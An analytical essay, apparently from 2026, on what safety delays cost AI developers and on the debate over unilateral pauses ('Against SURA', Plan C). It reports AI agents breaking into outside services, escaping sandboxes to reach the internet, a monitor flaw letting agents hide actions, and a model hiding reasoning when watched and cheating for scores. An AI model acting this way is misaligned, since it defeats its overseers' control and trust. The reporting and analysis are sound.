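Restricting access to a product can make it more valuable. In April, when Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected organisations, Nolan (2026) reported early estimates that it could charge them about five times the price of Opus, its previous best model. Many of these organisations were the large companies and security customers that Anthropic most wanted to win. But Anthropic also agreed to cover the first $100 million of their costs, and the estimates were made before it had settled on a price. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost no more than the publicly available Fable 5.2, so Anthropic no longer earned a premium from vetting customers.

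Precautions also prevent expensive failures. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already on sale "at significant expense". The company also can't count on insurance for the worst cases. It told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

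A developer gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Boston 25 News quotes another passage in the filing, in which Anthropic says that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Suppose an incident would cost each of four developers $10 billion, and one of them can lower its probability by 1 in 200 for $100 million. The precaution saves that developer an expected $50 million and its three rivals $150 million. The four together gain $100 million, but the one that pays loses $50 million, and these figures leave out the public's losses. Self-interest will therefore lead developers to do some safety work, but less than would be worthwhile even for the industry alone.

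### Which duties fit inside seven weeks

The next table compares several delays with the median stay at the top. It assumes that the developer can do nothing else during a delay, so it shows the most that the developer could lose from each one.

| Delay | Length | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's access to o3 | 3 weeks | 43% |
| OpenAI's extension of its monitoring | about 5 weeks | 71% |
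| The two-month repair | about 60 days | 122% |
| Sharma's stress test | 90 days | 184% |
| Anthropic's wait from February to June | about 4 months | 245% |

Testing and monitoring take much less time than these maximums if the developer starts early, and the running costs of filters and disclosure hardly affect the release date. On these figures, a developer can carry out three of the four basic duties (testing, containment and truthful disclosure) by giving up only a small fraction of its lead, if it prepares before the model is finished. A security problem serious enough to hold up training would take more of the lead.

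Unlike the other three duties, the stated limit places almost no burden on a developer until a model goes past it. If the safeguards aren't ready by then, the developer may have to wait for months, which could use up its whole lead. If one release in five led to a 90-day delay, the average would be only 18 days per release, but the full delay would fall on one release and could put the developer behind its rivals. The claim that competition doesn't excuse neglect is therefore strongest for the three less burdensome duties. A developer can reduce the burden of the limit by working on the safeguards before it needs them. Anthropic's filters suggest this, since they now cost about a twentieth as much to run as they did in 2025.

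Most of the figures needed to settle the harder cases are missing. Amodei doesn't say how many customers the biological filters drove away or how many weeks of its lead Anthropic lost by delaying Mythos. Leading developers generally don't publish what they spend on containing models during testing, or let outsiders audit what share of their computing goes to safety. This section has more figures from Anthropic than from any other developer because Anthropic publishes the most about itself, and a company with less money or weaker engineers might have to give up more to take the same precautions.

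## Developers that held back, and what followed

Judging by the figures so far, a long wait can use up a developer's whole lead. Several developers have waited anyway, and their experience gives some idea of whether the losses are as bad as developers fear. The record is short, though, and most of it dates from 2026.

The early cases involved much smaller markets. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse, but it had hardly any customers to lose. Anthropic trained its first Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude reached the public only in the first quarter of 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic gave up the chance to start the boom in AI products, and its restraint delayed that boom by a few months at most.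 Coming second didn't stop it from overtaking OpenAI in revenue by 2026.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The delay was easier for the company because it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, during that time and was winning customers while it held back its best system.

### Withholding Claude Mythos

Amodei says that holding Mythos back from February to June used up much of Anthropic's lead. This is the only estimate of what Anthropic gave up by waiting, and it is hard to check against the company's accounts. The next table combines figures from Financial Express and The Indian Express. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

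| 2026 | Revenue | Compared with the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though it held back Mythos-class models from most customers until June. Growth slowed once those customers could buy one. Holding back probably didn't cause the growth, since businesses were buying Anthropic's other models in huge quantities. The later slowdown had other causes, such as the unpopular rule about storing customers' data.

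When revenue grows this fast, a company can forgo a large amount without anyone outside being able to tell. If an earlier release had brought in another 10% in the second quarter, or about $1.2 billion, revenue would have grown 2.7 times instead of 2.4 times.

Anthropic also kept its rank, at least for a while. At the start of June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Axios credited Anthropic's early focus on business customers and warned that the lead might not last.

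The public's gain from the wait is even less certain. Amodei says many companies secured their systems before models that are good at hacking became widely available, but he doesn't say how many. Other developers were also catching up. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic considered GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in February, criminals might have had such a tool more than half a year before GLM-5.3 provided a substitute. However, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of Anthropic, says that despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it.

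### The dispute with the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense. Fudan University describes Anthropic's Claude as the first frontier model the government authorised for its classified networks. In February 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused.

The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than two days' revenue at the rate Anthropic reached that spring. The department's threats were much more serious. It could label the company a "supply chain risk", which would discourage military contractors from using Claude, or try to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. Zvi reports in *AI #157* that the department asked two large contractors how much they relied on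 Claude. Two prediction markets on almost the same question put the chance of the label at 37% and 22%. The price of a bet that Anthropic would release Claude 5 within the year fell from 95% to 90%. Zvi treats that bet as a rough measure of whether the government would destroy the company.

Trump then banned federal use of Anthropic's technology, and the department did apply the label. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

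Its business nevertheless kept growing. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. Nobody has published how many of the people who downloaded it became paying customers, but a million subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, more than the whole contract. According to The Indian Express, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year on Claude rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Some contractors may have left or stayed away, but there is no count of them.

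When Anthropic's board decided to refuse, it faced a substantial chance of losing military contractors and a small chance of losing the company. One should judge the decision by those risks, just as one judges the doctor Jill by what she knew when she chose a drug. By that standard, the refusal was probably the largest sacrifice Anthropic has been prepared to make. The refusal doesn't show that customers usually reward restraint, since few precautions involve a public quarrel with a president, and precautions such as checking the internet connection on a test machine don't attract customers.

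### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after one of its models reached the internet against the rules. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it did so partly because of the break-in and partly because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the most serious category of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, while smaller runs, other research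 and product work continued. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the largest run on 28 August.

OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it doesn't put a figure on either. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Zvi listed the model among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth that quarter. So the pause did OpenAI no visible harm in the market, but Astra was nearly finished when the pause began. Pausing a large training run mainly delays later models, and customers wouldn't notice that delay because they don't yet know about those models.

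The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and also stopped running them internally. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the week-and-a-half pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers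 have since released a corrected version, so the pause also helped make software safer for people with no connection to OpenAI.

It is harder to tell how safe OpenAI itself became. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes.

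OpenAI did not announce the end of the pause until 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training. Until then, outsiders might have thought it was still waiting. If a rival was holding back because OpenAI was, it would have waited until the announcement, twice as long as OpenAI did.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra differed because tests revealed the problem. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company abandoned a public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

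This is close to what the basic safety duties require. OpenAI tested the model, got a bad result and didn't release it. The decision probably affected its rank for some weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in late October Zvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model and would keep the lead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. The November flagship releases followed soon afterwards. Opus 5.5 might have stayed ahead of GPT-6.1 anyway, so we can't attribute all of those weeks to OpenAI's restraint.

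### Quieter delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also had accidents, in which its models broke into real organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said that after the discovery it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, which are simulated workplaces or computer systems where a model practises tasks. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the announcement, so customers saw little sign of a delay. Pausing some environments may set a developer back less than pausing all training, since the model can practise safer skills in the meantime, but it may end up weaker at the skills it didn't practise.

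Meta's case offers even less evidence. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay of a Muse model as evidence that a company can act responsibly by itself, implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. Meta was already behind the three leaders and earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose from a late model than a company that depends on selling access to its models. But a trailing company also has a stronger reason to hurry if it wants to catch up.

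### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. This is the only long training delay so far that, by the developer's account, didn't follow an accident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted at least six weeks to protect the model against theft and to improve its methods for making the model behave as intended. The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

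Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A hundred people is about 2% of its staff, but a larger share of those who build new models. The engineers have repaired some 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and now train sensitive models on isolated machines. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the delay.

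Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is also experimenting with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build more capable ones. Safety research is exempt. During those two weeks, its researchers can still use the previous model, so Anthropic loses only the extra help the new one would have given.

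Six weeks is 86% of the median stay at the top, and Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". Tech Trenches recounts that METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, found its models improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). At twice the speed, a six-week delay may lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have at the old pace. But a late start to pretraining need not delay the release by as much, because the company can use the time to prepare data and fix problems that would otherwise have interrupted the run.

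Rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Google had presumably planned the releases long before it knew of Anthropic's delay, so although they show that it didn't stop, they aren't evidence that it sped up to take advantage.

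Tech Trenches raises a more basic doubt about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. The models that brought in money arrived on time, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay wasn't new either, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. The blog still believes the delay was real, because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and it makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay that the delay happened.

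The share price doesn't show what the delay cost. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that the shares fell below their first-day price on 25 November. They rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day, and investors had known about the delay for five weeks.

Investors who disliked the delay could have done little about it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. A developer controlled by ordinary shareholders might find the same delay much harder to defend, so Anthropic's freedom to wait doesn't prove that every listed company has it.

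### Calvin and Amodei count the sacrifices

Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, began his October exchange with Amodei by asking what kind of company Anthropic really was. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law had just leaked, and Calvin thought the company's answer to the critics had missed the point. He listed nine things it had done in the past year that looked more like racing than restraint. Amodei answered publicly on 21 October. The table follows Zvi's account and groups Calvin's nine charges by Amodei's reply.

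| Calvin's charges | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace |
| A new safety policy without the old promise to stop alone; a weaker compliance document with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally | The company needs flexibility |
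| A letter to Congress that blamed break-ins on misconfiguration; a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override many state laws | The company could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei countered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Four have come up already: the biological filters, the delay with Mythos, the quarrel with the Department of War and the refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. The other five were its support for SB 53, his call for the government to have the power to block releases, its support for limits on chip exports to China, its long safety reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that the nine decisions far outweighed Calvin's list.

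The two lists are hard to weigh against each other because they cover different things. Calvin's shows that Anthropic kept building capacity to go faster, and Amodei's shows that it sometimes gave up money or goodwill. Both can be true, since a company can make such sacrifices and still move too fast.

Of Amodei's nine items, only the wait with Mythos delayed the release of a finished model. The filters and the reports are basic safety duties that Anthropic had to fulfill anyway, so it deserves credit mainly for doing them well. Three of the remaining items are positions on government policy. Those can hurt Anthropic (Amodei says the chip limits strained relations with partners it depends on), but limits on Chinese rivals may also help it. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision, but Zvi doesn't believe in such schemes.

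Amodei's reply to the first group of charges is the least satisfying. He answers that the spending began before he called for a slower pace, but that doesn't explain why it should continue at the same rate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports Calvin's strongest point, that Anthropic's staff would have condemned the same nine acts if OpenAI had committed them. That is a good test for any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals, and Amodei would have answered it better by naming something OpenAI did that he had excused for the same reasons. Six weeks later, however, he announced a delay in the kind of work Calvin had complained about.

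Amodei has a theory of how a leading company makes others more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. If he is right, a developer regains part of what it gives up by holding back, through better staff and more careful rivals.

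The evidence for this theory is mixed. OpenAI restricted its own hacking model in November, months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos, and it matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But no competitor copied the rule about storing customers' data, and OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities gave it separate reasons to restrict a hacking model. Zvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also encourages everyone else to race. Amodei concedes this and says a company can also set an example from second place, though with less influence.

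### What would have happened anyway

Measuring how much a developer loses by holding back would require two similar developers, only one of which waited. The industry has no such pair. Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed training, but Google has its own chips, a search business and billions of users. Comparing a developer with its own past works no better. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was 1,368% higher than a year before. When sales can grow that fast, a delay could cost a developer a tenth of its sales, and outsiders couldn't distinguish the loss from an ordinary bad month.

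The causes of the delays also limit what one can infer from them.

| Restraint | Length | What prompted it, by the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | About 4 months | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | An attack by its own agents, and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
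| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | An escape by its own model |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No release | Bad results in internal tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Precaution, without an incident |

Three of these six followed the developer's own accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into a stranger's servers would probably have to stop for a while whatever its values, because regulators, customers and its own engineers would insist on it. Such a pause is weak evidence that the company would give up its position to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet. It also makes precaution look like a bigger sacrifice than it is. OpenAI's two pauses interrupted training for a total of 25 days, partly because the company had been careless, and better monitoring in the spring might have avoided many of those days.

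The list is also selective. A developer with a good lead and a lot of cash can wait more safely, so the companies that have waited are mostly those that were least likely to be ruined by it. Anthropic held Mythos back when it believed it was months ahead. A small company that delayed its only product and ran out of money might never have made the news, and a large one that decided against a delay had no reason to announce that decision. These cases don't show what would happen to a developer in second or third place with six months of cash.

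Most of what outsiders know about these delays comes from the companies. Amodei and Altman chose which delays to describe and when, and each had a business reason to look responsible. The evaluators now working inside the companies could confirm dates and check whether a pause covered what the developer claims. But Zvi reports that the companies promised evaluators the same access as employees and haven't fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. Until the evaluators can inspect the training schedules, outsiders will have to take a developer's word for how long it waited and how much it lost.

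## Whether a developer should stop while rivals continue

Every developer that held back in 2026 meant to continue afterwards. Some critics think a company that believes its product might kill everyone should stop building it, whatever its rivals do. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked this view in his essay "Against SURA". Many who replied share his fear of AI, so the argument was largely about what stopping would achieve.

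SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In the passage Zvi quotes, Alexander defines it as the idea that this is "the only ethical course" for people, companies and countries, and he complains that it includes no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway. Under SURA, a developer that is serious about alignment (making an AI system's goals match the ones its developers intend) must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue.

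### Alexander's two plans

In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a pause that America and China would both observe, while an opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. The supporter doesn't think a one-sided pause would work either. In "Against SURA", Alexander calls the worldwide pause Plan A. He thinks it is the best option but probably won't happen. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the most common objections to it, starting with the claims that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either.

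Alexander's Plan C is for a world in which nobody arranges a global pause. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, breaks it into four steps:

1. The companies that care about alignment race, and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They turn all their efforts to making one AI system safe.
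4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

The idea predates the essay. Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, imagining that developers might pause near superintelligence to analyse their systems in minute detail. Alexander speculates that DeepMind had hoped to gather all the talent in one careful company so that nobody would have to hurry.

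Alexander argues that stopping now would wreck Plan C. If the companies that worry about alignment leave the race, companies that don't will take the lead, and no careful company will have time to use when the dangerous moment comes. Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and ways to check that countries keep their word, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. Telling those companies to stop and those people to resign would sacrifice Plan C in an attempt to help Plan A. Alexander expects Plan A to fail anyway, and he thinks this sacrifice would reduce Plan A's chances.

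### "Someone else will do it"

Alexander says SURA makes sense only on certain assumptions, one of which is that racing to superintelligence is wrong regardless of its results. Zvi doesn't usually judge acts that way, but he thinks this one seems wrong in itself. He completely rejects the defence that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway, which he regards as the familiar excuse for doing evil.

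Alexander had also compared working on advanced AI with paying to use it, since both help the companies. Zvi finds the comparison appalling, and the amounts support him. A customer who pays $20 a month provides about one part in 280 million of what Anthropic earned at its third-quarter rate. Glover's principle holds that each contributor to a shared harm has caused a share of it. By that principle, a leading developer's share is enormous compared with the customer's tiny one.

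Zvi nevertheless accepts that the balance of benefits and harms must at some point be able to outweigh the wrong of building dangerous AI. He wants people who go ahead to have a very good reason and to acknowledge that the wrong remains. This leaves room for the lesser-evil argument that a worse developer would win instead, though it sets a high standard of proof.

Zvi also replies that he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even Plan C slightly, although he isn't sure. An engineer who resigns in public, for example, might make the remaining staff and their managers take alignment more seriously. He agrees with Alexander that a large share of the world's chances depends on carrying out Plan C well, and calls this the essay's strongest point. Plan C would fail if every careful company and employee stopped, but few people demand that.

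This reply works better for engineers than for companies. A company with thousands of employees can lose one engineer and keep its lead. But only about three developers are near the front, and if just one of them would use its lead to work on safety, Plan C is no longer possible if that developer stops.

### When every side thinks it is the good one

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises Plan C using a distinction from Alexander's earlier essay on political argument. Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A lead in AI seems to be the second kind of weapon. Buterin compares "Against SURA" with a belligerent post by an American entrepreneur and finds that, despite their different tones, both argue that we are the good side and so should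 build powerful AI before the bad side does.

The industry's history gives this objection some support. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the blogger Alberto writes that xAI was founded so that Anthropic wouldn't win, Anthropic so that OpenAI wouldn't, and OpenAI so that DeepMind wouldn't. That account is simplified, but if it is even roughly right, several groups have tried to ensure that a careful developer wins the race, and each attempt has added a competitor.

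Alexander could answer that some developers are more careful than others, even if they all claim to be. An outsider with access to their records might be able to tell which. But inspection wouldn't settle every conflict that worries Buterin, who thinks both sides often have a good claim to be right. Two equally careful developers might still want their AI to serve different values, and Plan C ends with the winner's AI loose in the world. An American developer that believes in Plan C could ask whether it would be content for an equally careful Chinese company with a longer lead to carry out the same plan. If it wouldn't, its case for racing depends on something besides safety.

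Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Stopping passes this test, since there would be no race if everyone stopped. But the test doesn't settle what one developer should do when it knows others will ignore the rule, which is the situation Alexander wrote about.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Alexander puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, or a little less than half that if companies carry out a really good version of Plan C. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this confidence "extremely wild". In the exchange that Zvi reprints, Habryka can't believe that one group working alone would solve alignment with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months.

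Even six months may be optimistic, because the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. Plan C needs a lead only over companies that don't care about alignment, and that lead could be longer if the nearest rivals do care and join the pause. But open models, which careless people can also run, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

Whether four months is enough depends on how fast AI systems can do the research. In an older comment on pausing, Alexander wrote that how hard alignment is matters less than whether 10,000 copies of a future model could solve it if each worked for what would feel to it like a century, a total of a million years of research. To do a century of work in a one-year lead, each copy would have to work 100 times as fast as a person. With a four-month lead, it would have to work 300 times as fast. Alexander also assumed that AI would improve fairly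 gradually in that period, with each new generation taking months rather than days.

More research doesn't help if nobody can trust it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training models on human judgements, doesn't think anyone can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. If the 10,000 copies had the same fault, they might produce a lot of alignment research that looked convincing but was wrong.

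Zvi thinks Plan C could work roughly as Alexander hopes, with temporary fixes holding long enough for AI systems to take over the research. But he rejects Alexander's suggestion that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people. He also thinks it reasonable to put the chance of disaster above 90%. The strategy may fail even if carried out well, the companies may carry it out badly, and people may use a perfectly obedient superintelligence in ways that end in disaster.

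Others think the problem is much easier. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, treats alignment as a process already under way. He compares the year's break-ins to crash tests on cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed, which would make any car look unsafe. The comparison fits the Hugging Face tests in one respect, since OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, but crash tests don't normally injure people outside the laboratory. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, is sceptical of catastrophe claims in general. They expect the new risks to resemble old ones and the remedies to be less sweeping than either side imagines.

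Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, supports Alexander but thinks catastrophe is not near. If he is right about that, a developer that stops now gives up a lot to prevent something that won't happen for years, and it may have nothing left to give up when the danger arrives. But a distant catastrophe also weakens the case for racing. Leads have usually lasted weeks, so a lead gained this year would probably disappear long before anyone needed it. A developer that agreed with Decker could reject SURA, but it would have little reason to hurry for the sake of Plan C.

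Whether a careful developer should stop also depends on how hard alignment is. If a few months of intensive work could solve most of the problem, the developer could use its lead to do that work, and stopping for good would waste the lead. If the problem needs decades, a lead of a few months would make almost no difference, and only a much longer pause by all developers would help.

### Whether the developer would spend its lead on safety

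Under Plan C, a company would stop selling its newest and best work when it could earn the most from it. Amodei writes in his second essay on pacing, in a passage Zvi quotes, that Anthropic has often made choices of this kind, giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The long wait with Mythos and the six-week delay to pretraining support his claim. But both were much shorter and less costly than the halt Plan C would require, and neither came when superintelligence seemed days away.

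But a developer can give up some of its lead and still release a model without knowing whether it is safe. Rodriguez (2026) describes such a case in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. When outsiders tested OpenAI's Astra for safety, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe. OpenAI, which had earlier paused its largest training run for several weeks, released it anyway.

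Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, doubts that Anthropic would ever stop. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he describes Anthropic's talk of an option to slow down as "cost-free" rhetoric timed for its share sale, and predicts that the company will keep pointing to China and rush ahead. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, which counts somewhat against this prediction. The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* treats using America's whole lead for safety as an "optimistic alternative case" and doesn't assume it will happen by default.

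Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before co-founding Resolution, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*. His reply to Alexander is more general. He thinks companies handle conditional promises badly, and Anthropic's decision to drop its own promise to pause gives him some support. Plan C is also a conditional promise, to stop once AI becomes dangerous enough. The company itself would decide whether that point had come, with tired engineers, impatient investors and possibly a rival a few weeks behind.

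A government could make the company keep its promise, but Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI law would have made that difficult. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the government could have halted a training run only by persuading a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that no lesser measure would work. Each order would have expired after 45 days, and the government would have had to prove its whole case again to renew it.

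Employees might do better. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a follow-up to the dispute, argues that a dozen top researchers could make a company negotiate by threatening to walk out, because they would be hard to replace. Organised staff could demand that the company write down in advance what would make it stop, then refuse to work past that point. This would make Plan C more believable. It would also require safety-minded people to stay in the company, as Alexander wants, but be willing to leave, as his opponents want.

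If the developer is unlikely to use its lead for safety, the argument for saving it fails even if alignment is easy. Stopping early might then be better simply because the developer will actually do it. Christiano gives another reason for some restraint now. He thinks AI development should probably slow down until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters. A company that has never stopped a large training run may not know how to do so safely.

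### What a public stop achieves

No leading developer has stopped for good, so the closest evidence comes from people who resigned. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a post that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity*, he left two months before his shares would have vested. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that the post drew more than 170 million views. He appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and lawmakers cited his resignation.

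Within days, Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon. Zeteo collected similar statements from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon and Irving, within 72 hours. Amodei then published his call for a slowdown, and Hindustan Times reports that Altman and Musk also called for one that week.

Governments did less. Understanding AI noted that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and that no AI law was likely to pass before the new year. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

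Coxon's case is also unusual. Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, but neither had nearly as much effect. A summer of break-ins by AI agents had already worried people when Coxon spoke, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction he caused.

Wiblin thinks public criticism works because companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. A company that stopped would send a stronger signal than one employee can, because it would give up billions and critics could hardly call that marketing. But a rival might respond by hiring its engineers and taking its customers. Kim observes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that no developer wants to be the first to slow down.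 The pauses of 2026 didn't visibly lead rivals to stop, though they were probably too short to test whether a pause could.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, from an older round of this debate, raises the question of what happens if a temporary pause doesn't lead to a global one. Supporters of stopping can't simply assume that it will, but one resignation did affect other people, so opponents can't assume that stopping would have no effect on anyone else.

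### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving proposes something between Plan C and stopping for good. A developer would begin a limited pause alone and end it if nobody followed. During the pause, its staff would move to safety and product work, so the company could keep earning money and improving its existing products. This avoids Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for a race that continues. It also depends less on a promise about the distant future, because the developer stops first and then sees what others do.

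To compare the three courses, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if careless developers win (close to Christiano's estimate for building AI as fast as possible) and 10% if a careful one carries out Plan C. Suppose also that a careful developer that keeps racing has a one-in-four chance of holding a useful lead when it matters and, if it does, a one-in-two chance of spending that lead on safety. Racing on would then lower the risk by 40 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 5 percentage points.

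Suppose that stopping for good raises the chance of a global pause by three points, and that a global pause would also reduce the risk to 10%. Stopping then lowers the risk by 40 × 3% = 1.2 points. A limited pause might reduce the chance of a useful lead to one in five and raise the chance of a global pause by two points. It would then lower the risk by 4.7 points, mostly because Plan C remains possible if no rivals pause too. The table shows the reduction in risk, in percentage points, when one assumption is changed at a time.

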